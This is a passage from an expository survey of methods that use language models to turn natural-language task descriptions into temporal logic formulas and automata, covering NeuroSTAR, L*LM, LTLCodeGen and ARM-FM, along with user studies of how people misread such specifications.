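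Suppose one candidate for the key task is correct and another leaves out the required order. Only one of them accepts the trace {d}, {k}, {c}. The judge only has to decide whether an agent that visits the door, then gets the key, then gets the card has done what the sentence asks, which is much easier than comparing two formulas. The same method would work on automata that a model wrote directly, since NeuroSTAR compares only the compiled automata.

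The table compares it with the average accuracy of the same models when prompted once with five examples. The last two rows leave out sentences that are ambiguous about early visits.

| Dataset | One formula | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| SynthNL | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| SpecNL | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| LangNL | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| ConfoNL, unambiguous | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| SynthNL, unambiguous | 97.4% | 100% |

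The gains are modest, and there is no gain on the full SynthNL set. When a sentence is ambiguous, as it is in the key task, it doesn't settle which verdict on a separating trace is right, so the judge has to guess too. Some datasets are also very small. LangNL has at most 24 test sentences after the researchers removed duplicates, so one formula changes the score by at least four points. They didn't compare NeuroSTAR with a simple vote among the four candidates, which would have shown how much the traces contribute.

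Long texts should give the method more differences between candidates to work with. On ConfoNL, whose sentences average nine words, all four candidates were equivalent for 87% of the inputs. On the sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, they were equivalent for only 25%. NeuroSTAR still reached agreement on 107 of 108 sections, all within eight rounds.

If all four candidates contain the same mistake, however, no trace separates them, and the process stops at once without catching it. Saha and colleagues accept this because they found that the models were right together much more often than they were wrong together. The driving-code example also contains errors that the method can't find, because every candidate uses the same list of propositions. One section of the code describes aggressive driving as speeding, following too closely, ignoring lane markings and so on.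 The list has a single proposition for aggressive driving, and the final formula requires only that this proposition never be true.

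## Procedures that combine the two routes

In NeuroSTAR, a language model judges traces to choose between formulas that other models wrote. A program can also build an automaton from such judgements, without the model writing any states or operators. In other procedures, the model writes code that builds a formula, or a small specification for each requirement, and a program completes the construction.

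### Learning an automaton from yes-or-no questions

Angluin's L\* algorithm, from 1987, learns a DFA by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a single trace belongs to the task. An equivalence query presents a complete DFA, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a trace on which it is wrong. L\* needs both because a finite number of membership answers is generally not enough to identify the target, as *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes.

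Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, use a language model as the teacher, but only for membership queries. Their preferred learner replaces equivalence queries with a search for disagreements:

1. A solver finds the two smallest DFAs that fit all the labelled traces so far.
2. The program picks a trace that one of them accepts and the other rejects, and asks the model whether it is a positive example.
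3. The model reasons in writing and then answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". A grammar restricts its output to this form.
4. The program adds a "yes" or "no" to the labelled traces and ignores an "unsure".

When the program has used up its budget of questions, it returns the smallest DFA that fits. For the key task, with one proposition per step, the first questions could be these:

| Trace | Candidates that disagree on it | Answer |
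|---|---|---|
| {k} | accept everything; accept nothing | no |
| {d} | accept nothing; accept once the agent has been at the door | no |
| {k}, {c}, {d} | accept nothing; accept once the agent has the card | yes |
| {k}, {c}, {d}, {a} | accept once the agent has the card; the same, but an alarm cancels the card | no |

The early candidates match the task poorly, but each answer eliminates one of them, and the candidates grow as the smaller ones run out. Eventually the program may query the model about the trace {d}, {k}, {c}, {d}, on which the two readings of the sentence differ. "Unsure" is a reasonable answer here. But if the model gives it for every trace with an early visit, DFA size can't distinguish the two readings, because both need six states. A DFA can also treat an early visit in other ways, such as making the agent fetch its key again. There are 18 six-state DFAs that fit every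 trace on which the two readings agree, so the result depends on which one the solver returns.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also tested the original L\*, which cannot handle "unsure" answers. They counted these answers as "no", which would produce the strict reading of the key task.

The learner also treats labels as unrelated symbols. If several propositions can hold at once, the six-state DFA has 96 transitions, and the learner has no information that {d, a} should have the same effect as {a}. The solver can choose any transition the labelled traces don't determine. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues mention automata with guards as a possible extension, which could reduce this problem.

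### What the questions guarantee

The output is always a valid DFA, and it agrees with every labelled example the user supplied. The program answers questions about those examples from a cache, so the model can't contradict them. But the model's own answers may be wrong, and the DFA has to fit the wrong ones too.

*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Khmelnitsky, 2022) found that L\* copes well with random wrong answers but poorly with structured ones. A language model's errors are probably often structured, since a model that overlooks a rule may do so on many traces. The published transcript from L\*LM shows how this could happen. When asked about a robot that recharges and then enters water, the model noted that the sequence included recharging and answered "yes" without checking the other two rules.

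When Danso and colleagues asked models whether traces satisfy formulas, the models were reliable on formulas with a single temporal operator, and their errors were concentrated in formulas with several nested operators. Judging one trace at a time is easier than writing an automaton, but it still gets harder as the task becomes more complicated.

### Adding demonstrations

L\*LM can also learn from demonstrations of the task. In the experiment, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid has to reach a recharging tile, avoid lava, and, if it enters water, dry off before recharging. In one demonstration, the wind pushes the robot into the water, and it takes a detour to a drying tile. The detour would be surprising if the robot could recharge while wet, so L\*LM treats "water, then recharge" as a likely negative example.

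The program repeats this guessing and the questions for several rounds, then keeps the DFA D with the lowest value of

U(D, ξ) = −log Pr(ξ | π_D) + λ · size(D),

where ξ is the demonstration and π_D is the behaviour expected of an agent whose task is D. The formula favours small automata that make the demonstration likely. For the key task, a demonstration in which the agent walks around the door to fetch the card first would favour the strict reading.

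The experiments used two demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B, an early open-weight model, with up to 32 questions per round. Without any questions, the program never found a DFA that scored as well as the correct one. More questions generally improved the score, and so did allowing "unsure" as an answer. Searching for disagreements worked at least as well as L\*, apparently because many of L\*'s questions made little difference and each added another chance of a wrong answer. Even when the prompt contained all three rules, the program needed 5 to 15 rounds with the demonstrations to find a good DFA.

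Many runs produced exactly the right DFA, and others produced one that was nearly indistinguishable from it on this grid. But the paper tests only one task and reports the score U rather than how often the DFA was correct. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues chose to ask questions partly because the DFAs that a model wrote directly in their early trials looked almost random. This reason is weaker now that newer models are better at writing automata, though the method may still be useful for unfamiliar automata.

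### Code that builds a formula

In *LTLCodeGen*, the model chooses the operators, but Python functions write them down. For the key task, the model would write something like this:

```
k, c, d, a = ap("key"), ap("card"), ap("door"), ap("alarm")
key_part  = ltl_eventually(ltl_and(k, ltl_eventually(d)))
card_part = ltl_eventually(ltl_and(c, ltl_eventually(d)))
no_alarm  = ltl_always(ltl_not(a))
return ltl_and(ltl_and(key_part, card_part), no_alarm)
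```

A program runs the code and gets a formula. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist or passes too many arguments, Python raises an error and the model tries again. The functions write the notation, so code that runs produces a well-formed formula. The model still has to nest the function calls correctly. If it put `no_alarm` inside the second `ltl_eventually`, the code would run and return the formula with the misplaced bracket.

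The system's developers tested it on a real robot in a room with objects such as a backpack, a microwave and chairs. The table gives results for 15 instructions that involve ordered or repeated visits, such as "Visit the desk, then the couch, and do not go by the chair". The "formula" columns are for NL2LTL.

| Outcome | GPT-4o, code | GPT-4o, formula | GPT-4o-mini, code | GPT-4o-mini, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
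| Robot completed the task | 15 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Well-formed formula, wrong plan | 0 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Malformed formula | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Code reduced both syntax errors and wrong plans for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o-mini it removed all nine syntax errors, but correct results rose by only two and wrong plans rose by seven. A wrong formula that parses is arguably worse than a malformed one, because the robot acts on it.

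Part of GPT-4o's gain came from the written explanation that the prompt's examples place before the code. Without that explanation, GPT-4o got nine of the 15 instructions right. Code made little difference on ten vaguer instructions, such as one about having no date on Valentine's Day and wanting to watch a romantic comedy. GPT-4o completed seven of these with code and six without. These instructions are hard because the model has to work out which object the person means, and a library of operators doesn't help with that.

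On three larger sets of robot instructions, the code version scored between 98.9% and 99.9%, and NL2LTL scored between 95.2% and 98.7%. The examples in the prompts came from the same sets, which favoured both systems.

A further test used 150 game maps on which a character has to reach several objectives in order. With the formula and a path planner, the system succeeded on 78.9% of the maps, while GPT-4o succeeded on 7.8% when it planned the path itself. Some of the system's failures resemble the key task. In these, the only route to the first objective passed through a later one, which the formula didn't allow. The model had written a formula for the strict reading of the task, but the looser reading would have allowed a path.

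### A tree instead of a formula

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, divide the work in a similar way, but their model writes a tree in JSON instead of code. The model first identifies the outermost part of a requirement, such as "always" or "in navigation mode", and then keeps splitting what is inside until only propositions remain. A program checks that each node has the right number and type of parts and uses fixed rules to translate the tree into LTL.

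The evaluation of Req2LTL, a tree-based system, used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o alone found 98.5% of the propositions but wrote only 49 correct formulas. For example, it read "unless" as a plain negation where the requirement meant "until", and it missed that "the output will be set" allowed some delay. Req2LTL wrote 99 correct formulas (88.4%), and all its formulas were well-formed. Some of the gain may come from Req2LTL's more detailed instructions, since GPT-4o had only a two-sentence prompt with no examples.

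*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, similarly concludes that this kind of decomposition reduces errors of meaning but doesn't eliminate them. It found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

### One small automaton per requirement

In code and in trees, the model still writes the whole structure of the formula. A program can take over more of the work if the requirements are independent. Suppose the agent has to get the key, get the card and never touch the alarm, with no door for now. Each requirement is a DFA with two states and one arrow:

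- The key part moves from *no key* to *has key* on k, and accepts in *has key*.
- The card part moves from *no card* to *has card* on c, and accepts in *has card*.
- The alarm part moves from *quiet* to *alarm* on a, and accepts in *quiet*.

The program then computes their cross-product, which has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

| Key part | Card part | Alarm part | Product state |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | no card | quiet | nothing |
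| has key | no card | quiet | key |
| no key | has card | quiet | card |
| has key | has card | quiet | both (accepting) |
| either | either | alarm | failed |

The last row stands for four combinations. None of them can lead to acceptance, so minimisation merges them and leaves five states. The model wrote three arrows, and the combined machine has nine.

The extra states are needed because the machine has to track both the key and the card. A model that writes the machine in one piece has to write the transition for picking up the key twice, once from *nothing* to *key* and once from *card* to *both*. In the product, the program copies a single transition from the key part to both places, so the model can't include one and omit the other. If the model leaves that transition out of the key part, no trace can succeed, and a simple check for reachable accepting states catches the mistake.

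The door must come after both the key and the card, so the model can write one part for "the key, then the door" and another for "the card, then the door", each with three states and three arrows. A separate part for "reach the door" would accept an agent that visits the door first. With the alarm part, the model writes seven arrows in total, and the product has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. The nine states with a past alarm merge into *failed*, which leaves the same ten states that progression produced for the formula. Minimisation reduces them to six.

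Parac and Ardon prompt the model to write every ban, including the one on touching the alarm, as transitions to a rejecting state inside the main machine instead of as a separate part. This suits a product that finishes when every part has finished, because an agent never completes "never touch the alarm", so a separate part for it would never finish. A DFA for the ban avoids this problem by accepting from the start.

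Combining two reward machines requires a separate rule for assigning rewards. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines a product of two reward machines that gives a reward of 1 when both have reached a terminal state. This product ignores the rewards in the separate machines, so any rewards for partial progress are lost unless the designer chooses a different rule.

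The parts don't have to use the same notation. LTLf can't express the three-triangle Loop, but a model can write it as three tuples and add a ban as the formula G !a. A program can then compile the ban, combine it with the loop, and give the loop's rewards only while the ban holds.

### Errors in the split

Parac and Ardon's results suggest that small parts are easier to write, but correct parts can still combine into an incorrect whole, as in the version of the key task with a separate part for the door. A program that combines the parts cannot recover the order stated in the sentence.

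Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, give some idea of how common such errors are. Their system, SynthTL, splits a long English specification into nested phrases, replaces each phrase with a placeholder, has a model translate the pieces, and substitutes the results back into one formula. They used it on a computer-chip communication protocol whose formulas average 434 symbols. For one component, a person checked 96 pieces and had to correct 18 formulas and 11 of the model's splits.

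## Which result people can check more easily

The person who corrected SynthTL's pieces needed to do more than understand temporal logic. Checking a specification involves three jobs:

- Reading: explaining in English what the specification requires.
- Predicting: deciding whether it accepts a particular trace.
- Noticing: realising that it differs from what someone meant, when no trace points to the difference.

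Suppose a model's formula for the key task lacks a single letter:

```
F(k & F d) & F(c & F d) & !a
```

Without the G, the formula forbids the alarm only at the first step. Someone who knows LTLf can explain this when asked what `!a` means, and can predict that the formula accepts the trace {k}, {a}, {c}, {d}. But to notice the mistake unprompted, they have to think of such a trace themselves.

### How people misread formulas

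Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team asked students and experienced researchers whether given traces satisfied formulas, what formulas meant in English, and how to write English statements as formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later asked similar questions about LTLf in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, and gave beginners questions about LTL. All the formulas were small and described things like three coloured lights.

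The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The first three rows come from the 2022 paper and the rest from the later one.

| Group | People | Predicting | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used LTL | 29 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| Students of LTLf, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
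| Students of LTLf, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a symposium on LTLf | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The prediction figures in the first three rows count only answers that the researchers attributed to a specific misconception, so the true error rates may be higher. Prediction also looks easier than it is, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

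Every group made the most errors when writing formulas, which supports having a language model write the formula and a person check it. But even people who worked with temporal logic misread 15% to 20% of these short formulas, and some of the common misconceptions would make a person miss a mistake in the key task.

Readers in the 2022 study often added an "always" that the formula did not contain. Such a reader would take the `!a` above to mean "never touch the alarm" and approve the formula.

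Another common error was to assume that F refers to the first step that fits. In the later study, 14 people translated "Red is on exactly once" as F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula also accepts traces in which red comes on several times, because F is satisfied by the last of them. A reader who made the same assumption about the formula with the misplaced bracket, which contains F(c ∧ F d ∧ G ¬a), would wrongly think that an alarm after the first card pickup ends the attempt.

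Some people also believed that x U y requires x to stop being true when y becomes true. They would read ¬d U k as requiring the agent to be at the door when it picks up the key, so they might reject a correct formula for the strict reading. A more common misconception, held by half of the 2021 students, was that x U y does not guarantee that y ever happens. That misconception doesn't matter here, because the strict formula also contains F d, which requires the agent to reach the door. Under either interpretation of "until", the agent cannot reach the door before it gets the key, so it must get the key.

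One question in the later study shows how much a short formula can hide. Students and researchers had to describe the LTLf formula

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

Each red light requires another two steps later, which requires yet another, so no finite trace that satisfies the formula can contain a red light. Seven answers stated instead that the trace must have at least three steps. The smallest automaton for this formula has two states, and any label with red leads from the first to the second, which rejects everything. Someone looking at a drawing of this automaton would probably see the problem at once.

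### Finding out whether a specification does its job

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested something close to noticing a faulty specification. Their 62 participants included members of the general public and 13 people familiar with formal methods. Each person saw a grid set up for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some such plans could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical conditions and time limits to operators such as F and G.

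Each participant judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers. A specification could appear as a formula, as indented English text, or as a decision tree. On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong when a plan could follow the specification and still lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan. That habit would fail on the key task, because the trace {k}, {c}, {d} satisfies the correct formula as well as the formula without G, the one with the misplaced bracket and the one that doesn't enforce the order.

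The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. With 1,860 answers, the experiment would probably have revealed a very large difference between formats. A specification's length and nesting also had no significant effect, but the longest specification had only 49 symbols. People with more knowledge of formal methods scored somewhat higher (correlation 0.28). However, the 13 participants who knew the subject well were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

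A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether active learning, in which learners work with the material instead of only reading it, would help people. Accuracy averaged 65%, with no significant difference between people who had no active learning, people who had it, and people who also received feedback.

Claims that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret are usually untested. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about their specifications, and none had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

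### Formulas and diagrams

None of these experiments compared a formula with a state diagram or used reward machines. The decision trees are the closest thing to a state diagram, but their nodes are conditions to check, not stages of a task. The lack of a difference between trees and formulas is therefore weak evidence about automata.

Other experiments show that notation can affect how correctly people write rules. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had 215 people write compliance rules in LTL, in an event processing language, or with specification patterns, which are fixed phrases such as "k precedes d". The rules written with patterns were more often correct overall, though more advanced users did about equally well with the event language. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, Czepa and Zdun studied how well people understand the same three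 notations, which did not include automata.

Without direct evidence, this comparison of formulas and diagrams is based on what each requires of a reader. To predict what an automaton will do, a reader looks up one transition per step and has to remember only the current state. On the trace {c}, {d}, {k}, {d}, the automaton that ignores early visits goes from *nothing* to *card*, stays there, and then moves to *both* and *done*. With the formula, the reader has to find a key pickup with a door visit at the same step or later, do the same for the card, and check for alarms.

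This isn't hard for the key task, but nesting makes it harder. If the ban on the alarm ends at the door, the formula needs six nested "until" operators. The automaton has the same six states as before and differs only in what happens after *done*. The change would make the formula much harder to read but would be barely noticeable in the diagram.

A full transition table also has a row for reaching the door with nothing, so the reader can see what happens on an early visit. The formula has no separate part for this case. But the tuple format used by Li and colleagues leaves out self-loops, so if the machine ignores early visits, no line describes them. If early visits fail, the condition appears in the first line. In this format, it is therefore harder for a user to notice that the machine wrongly ignores early visits than that it wrongly fails them.

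A diagram loses its advantage as the number of possible orders grows. An automaton for visiting ten places in any order needs more than 5,000 arrows, too many for a person to inspect. With the formula, a reader can count the ten names and would probably notice if one were missing. A directly written automaton is just as easy to check if it is split into one small machine per place.

### What people corrected in ARM-FM

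*ARM-FM* records when a person had to help the language model with a reward machine. Three of the corrections show what people look for in practice.

In UnlockPickup, a MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door, the model's first machine had no transition for dropping the key, and the model added one after a person pointed this out. Someone reading a formula such as F(key ∧ F(open ∧ F box)) would have no particular reason to think of this case. But if the agent is rewarded only at the end, the omission wouldn't matter much, because the agent can't open the door until it fetches the key again.

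In KeyCorridor, where the agent searches several rooms for a key, the first machine gave too few rewards along the way. A person advised the model to add some, for example for going through doors. Readers can easily see the number of rewards in either notation. For example, a single formula with one reward gives none for partial progress. But how many the agent needs depends on how well it explores, which neither notation shows.

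In the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, the reward values led agents to a local optimum, a behaviour that is better than small variations of it but not the best overall. For example, one agent learned to grasp the object without moving it to the goal. A person changed the values but not the events. A formula contains no reward values, so someone reading it could not have found this problem. Someone reading the machine could see the values but would have to guess how they compare with the difficulty of each movement. The developers describe the problem in terms of what the agent did, so they probably discovered it during training.

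Only one of the three corrections, the missing transition, was about the logic of the task. In each case the person gave feedback in plain English or adjusted some numbers, which supports the developers' view that the machines are easy to modify but doesn't show that people find most of the errors.

At least one error seems to remain in the Meta-World machine, even though a person worked on its rewards. The published machine gives 0.20 when the gripper is near the object and 0.40 more when it grasps the object. If the gripper lets go, the machine subtracts 0.40 and returns to the start. An agent that keeps approaching, grasping and releasing therefore gains 0.20 each round, although the paper states that none of its machines has a cycle with a positive total reward. Twelve rounds earn 2.40, more than the 2.30 for carrying the object to the goal and finishing.

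The machine has only five states, and finding the loop takes three additions. A program that sums the rewards around every cycle would have found it immediately.

The published KeyCorridor machine lacks a transition for dropping the key, the same omission that a person caught in UnlockPickup. The omission does less harm here because the agent can't collect the reward for the key twice. A person reviewed this machine too, but their advice was about the lack of rewards.

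### Drawing the compiled automaton

Someone who chooses the formula route can still get a diagram, because a program can compile the formula and draw the resulting automaton. Converting an automaton into a formula is much harder, because the automaton may have no equivalent LTLf formula or only a very long one.

The diagram can reveal what the formula hides. Consider the misplaced bracket again:

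```
F(k & F d) & F(c & F d & G !a)
```

The smallest automaton for this formula has five states: *nothing*, *key*, *card*, *both* and *done*. Since there is no *failed* state, touching the alarm leads from *card* back to *nothing* and from *both* back to *key*, as if the agent had lost its card. It also leads from *done* to *key*. A person who expected the alarm to end the attempt would probably notice these arrows more easily than the misplaced bracket.

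But the states have these meaningful names only because a person has worked out what each one stands for. Compilers usually number them, and numbers make errors harder to see. Suppose a model writes the automaton directly and sends the agent to the wrong state when it already has the card and picks up the key. With names, the arrow goes from *card* to *key*, which looks suspicious because the agent should now have both. In the tuple format, the same error is

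```
(3, 2, k & !d & !a, 0)
```

and the reader has to remember what states 2 and 3 mean.

A compiler that uses progression can label each state with its remainder. For the correct formula, this works well, because the labels are short. The one for *key* is F(c ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a. With the misplaced bracket, even a simplified label for *card* is longer than the original formula:

```
F(k & F d) & (G !a | F(c & F d & G !a))
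```

Labels of this kind are always accurate, but they are least readable for the formulas that most need checking.

With either route, a language model can also give the states names that are easier to understand. The states in *ARM-FM* are numbered u0, u1 and so on, but the model also writes an English instruction for each one, which the agent uses to choose its actions and a person can read as a label. However, an instruction can be wrong without changing any transition or reward, so a test of the machine's rewards would not expose the mistake.

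Familiar names can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter on people trained in Z, a formal specification language. When specifications referred to things in the real world, participants relied on everyday assumptions about those things instead of the formal rules. Similarly, someone reading a reward machine might assume that it leaves a state called *has key* when the agent drops the key, even if it has no such transition.

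### Example traces

A person can judge an example trace without knowing either notation, because they only have to decide whether an agent that did these things in this order completed the task. In Saha and colleagues' test with Virginia's driving code, the raters usually agreed with the formulas, which is some evidence that people can make such judgments.

For the key task, six well-chosen traces are enough to expose all nine slips from the earlier table and to find out which reading the user has in mind.

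| What the agent does | Should it succeed? | What the trace can expose |
|---|---|---|
| card, key, door | yes | missing arrow from *card* to *both*; that arrow leading to *key*; missing arrow from *both* to *done*; the formula that requires both items at once |
| card, key | no | arrow from *card* straight to *done* |
| key, door, card | no | the two formulas that lose all or part of the order |
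| alarm, key, card, door | no | misplaced bracket |
| key, card, then door and alarm in the same step | no | overlapping guards |
| door, key, card, door | only if early visits don't count | which reading the specification follows |

The fifth trace also shows that the formula without G, from the start of this section, is wrong. The fourth trace does not show this, because an alarm at the first step violates that formula too.

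Good traces are easier to choose when the possible mistakes are already known. For a new specification, a program could choose traces that together use every transition or, if there are several candidates, traces on which they disagree, as in NeuroSTAR. The first method may not reveal a missing transition, because it only covers transitions that are already in the automaton.

How traces are presented also matters. In the 2021 round of the first study by Greenman and colleagues, which showed traces as text, 13 answers revealed confusion about the notation. Later rounds used pictures of each step, with arrows between them. In a later paper, Greenman and colleagues suggest other displays, such as the trace lengths that a formula accepts, or examples whose early steps satisfy only part of the condition inside an F. The second idea would suit people who assume that F picks the first matching step.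 They based these proposals on the errors people made and did not test them in the paper.

### Timelines, paraphrases and choices

Newcomb and Ochoa recommend ltl2timeline, a program that draws the temporal structure of an LTL formula as a timeline. They discuss it as an aid for people who don't know the logic but do not measure whether it helps. Greenman and colleagues decided against giving beginners a different LTL visualiser because nobody had validated it and they worried that misunderstandings about the pictures would get mixed up with misunderstandings about the logic.

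Another option is to translate the formula back into English, as the capture-the-flag experiment did, with one condition per line and nested parts indented. People liked this format best, but their judgments were not significantly more accurate than with the formulas. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols are only part of the difficulty. For example, a faithful paraphrase of F(k ∧ F d) is "at some point the agent picks up the key, and then or later it is at the door". A reader can understand every word and still not notice that this allows an earlier visit to the door.

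A paraphrase can also be unfaithful. Newcomb and Ochoa asked the models to write a short explanation with each formula, linking its parts to phrases in the requirement. Because the model has just read the requirement, it may explain what the formula should mean rather than what it does mean. For the formula without G, it could easily explain `!a` as "the agent never touches the alarm". It is safer for the English to come from a program or from a model that sees only the formula.

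Siu and colleagues also suggest countering people's tendency to approve whatever they see by showing them several specifications and asking which one is valid. In *Eventually, Understanding*, slides for a talk on LTL misconceptions, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use a similar format for x U y, with two English descriptions that differ in whether x has to become false when y becomes true. For the key task, the choice could be between an agent that may pass the door early and one that may not. The user doesn't need to see a formula or a diagram, and the question works equally well whichever one the model wrote.

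Simulation is better suited to finding problems with rewards. A person can move the agent by hand and watch the machine's state and the total reward after every step. They would easily see the reward rise each time the robot arm releases and grasps the object again. But a person who moves the arm competently would not get stuck at the grasp, so finding a local optimum still requires training an agent and watching what it learns.
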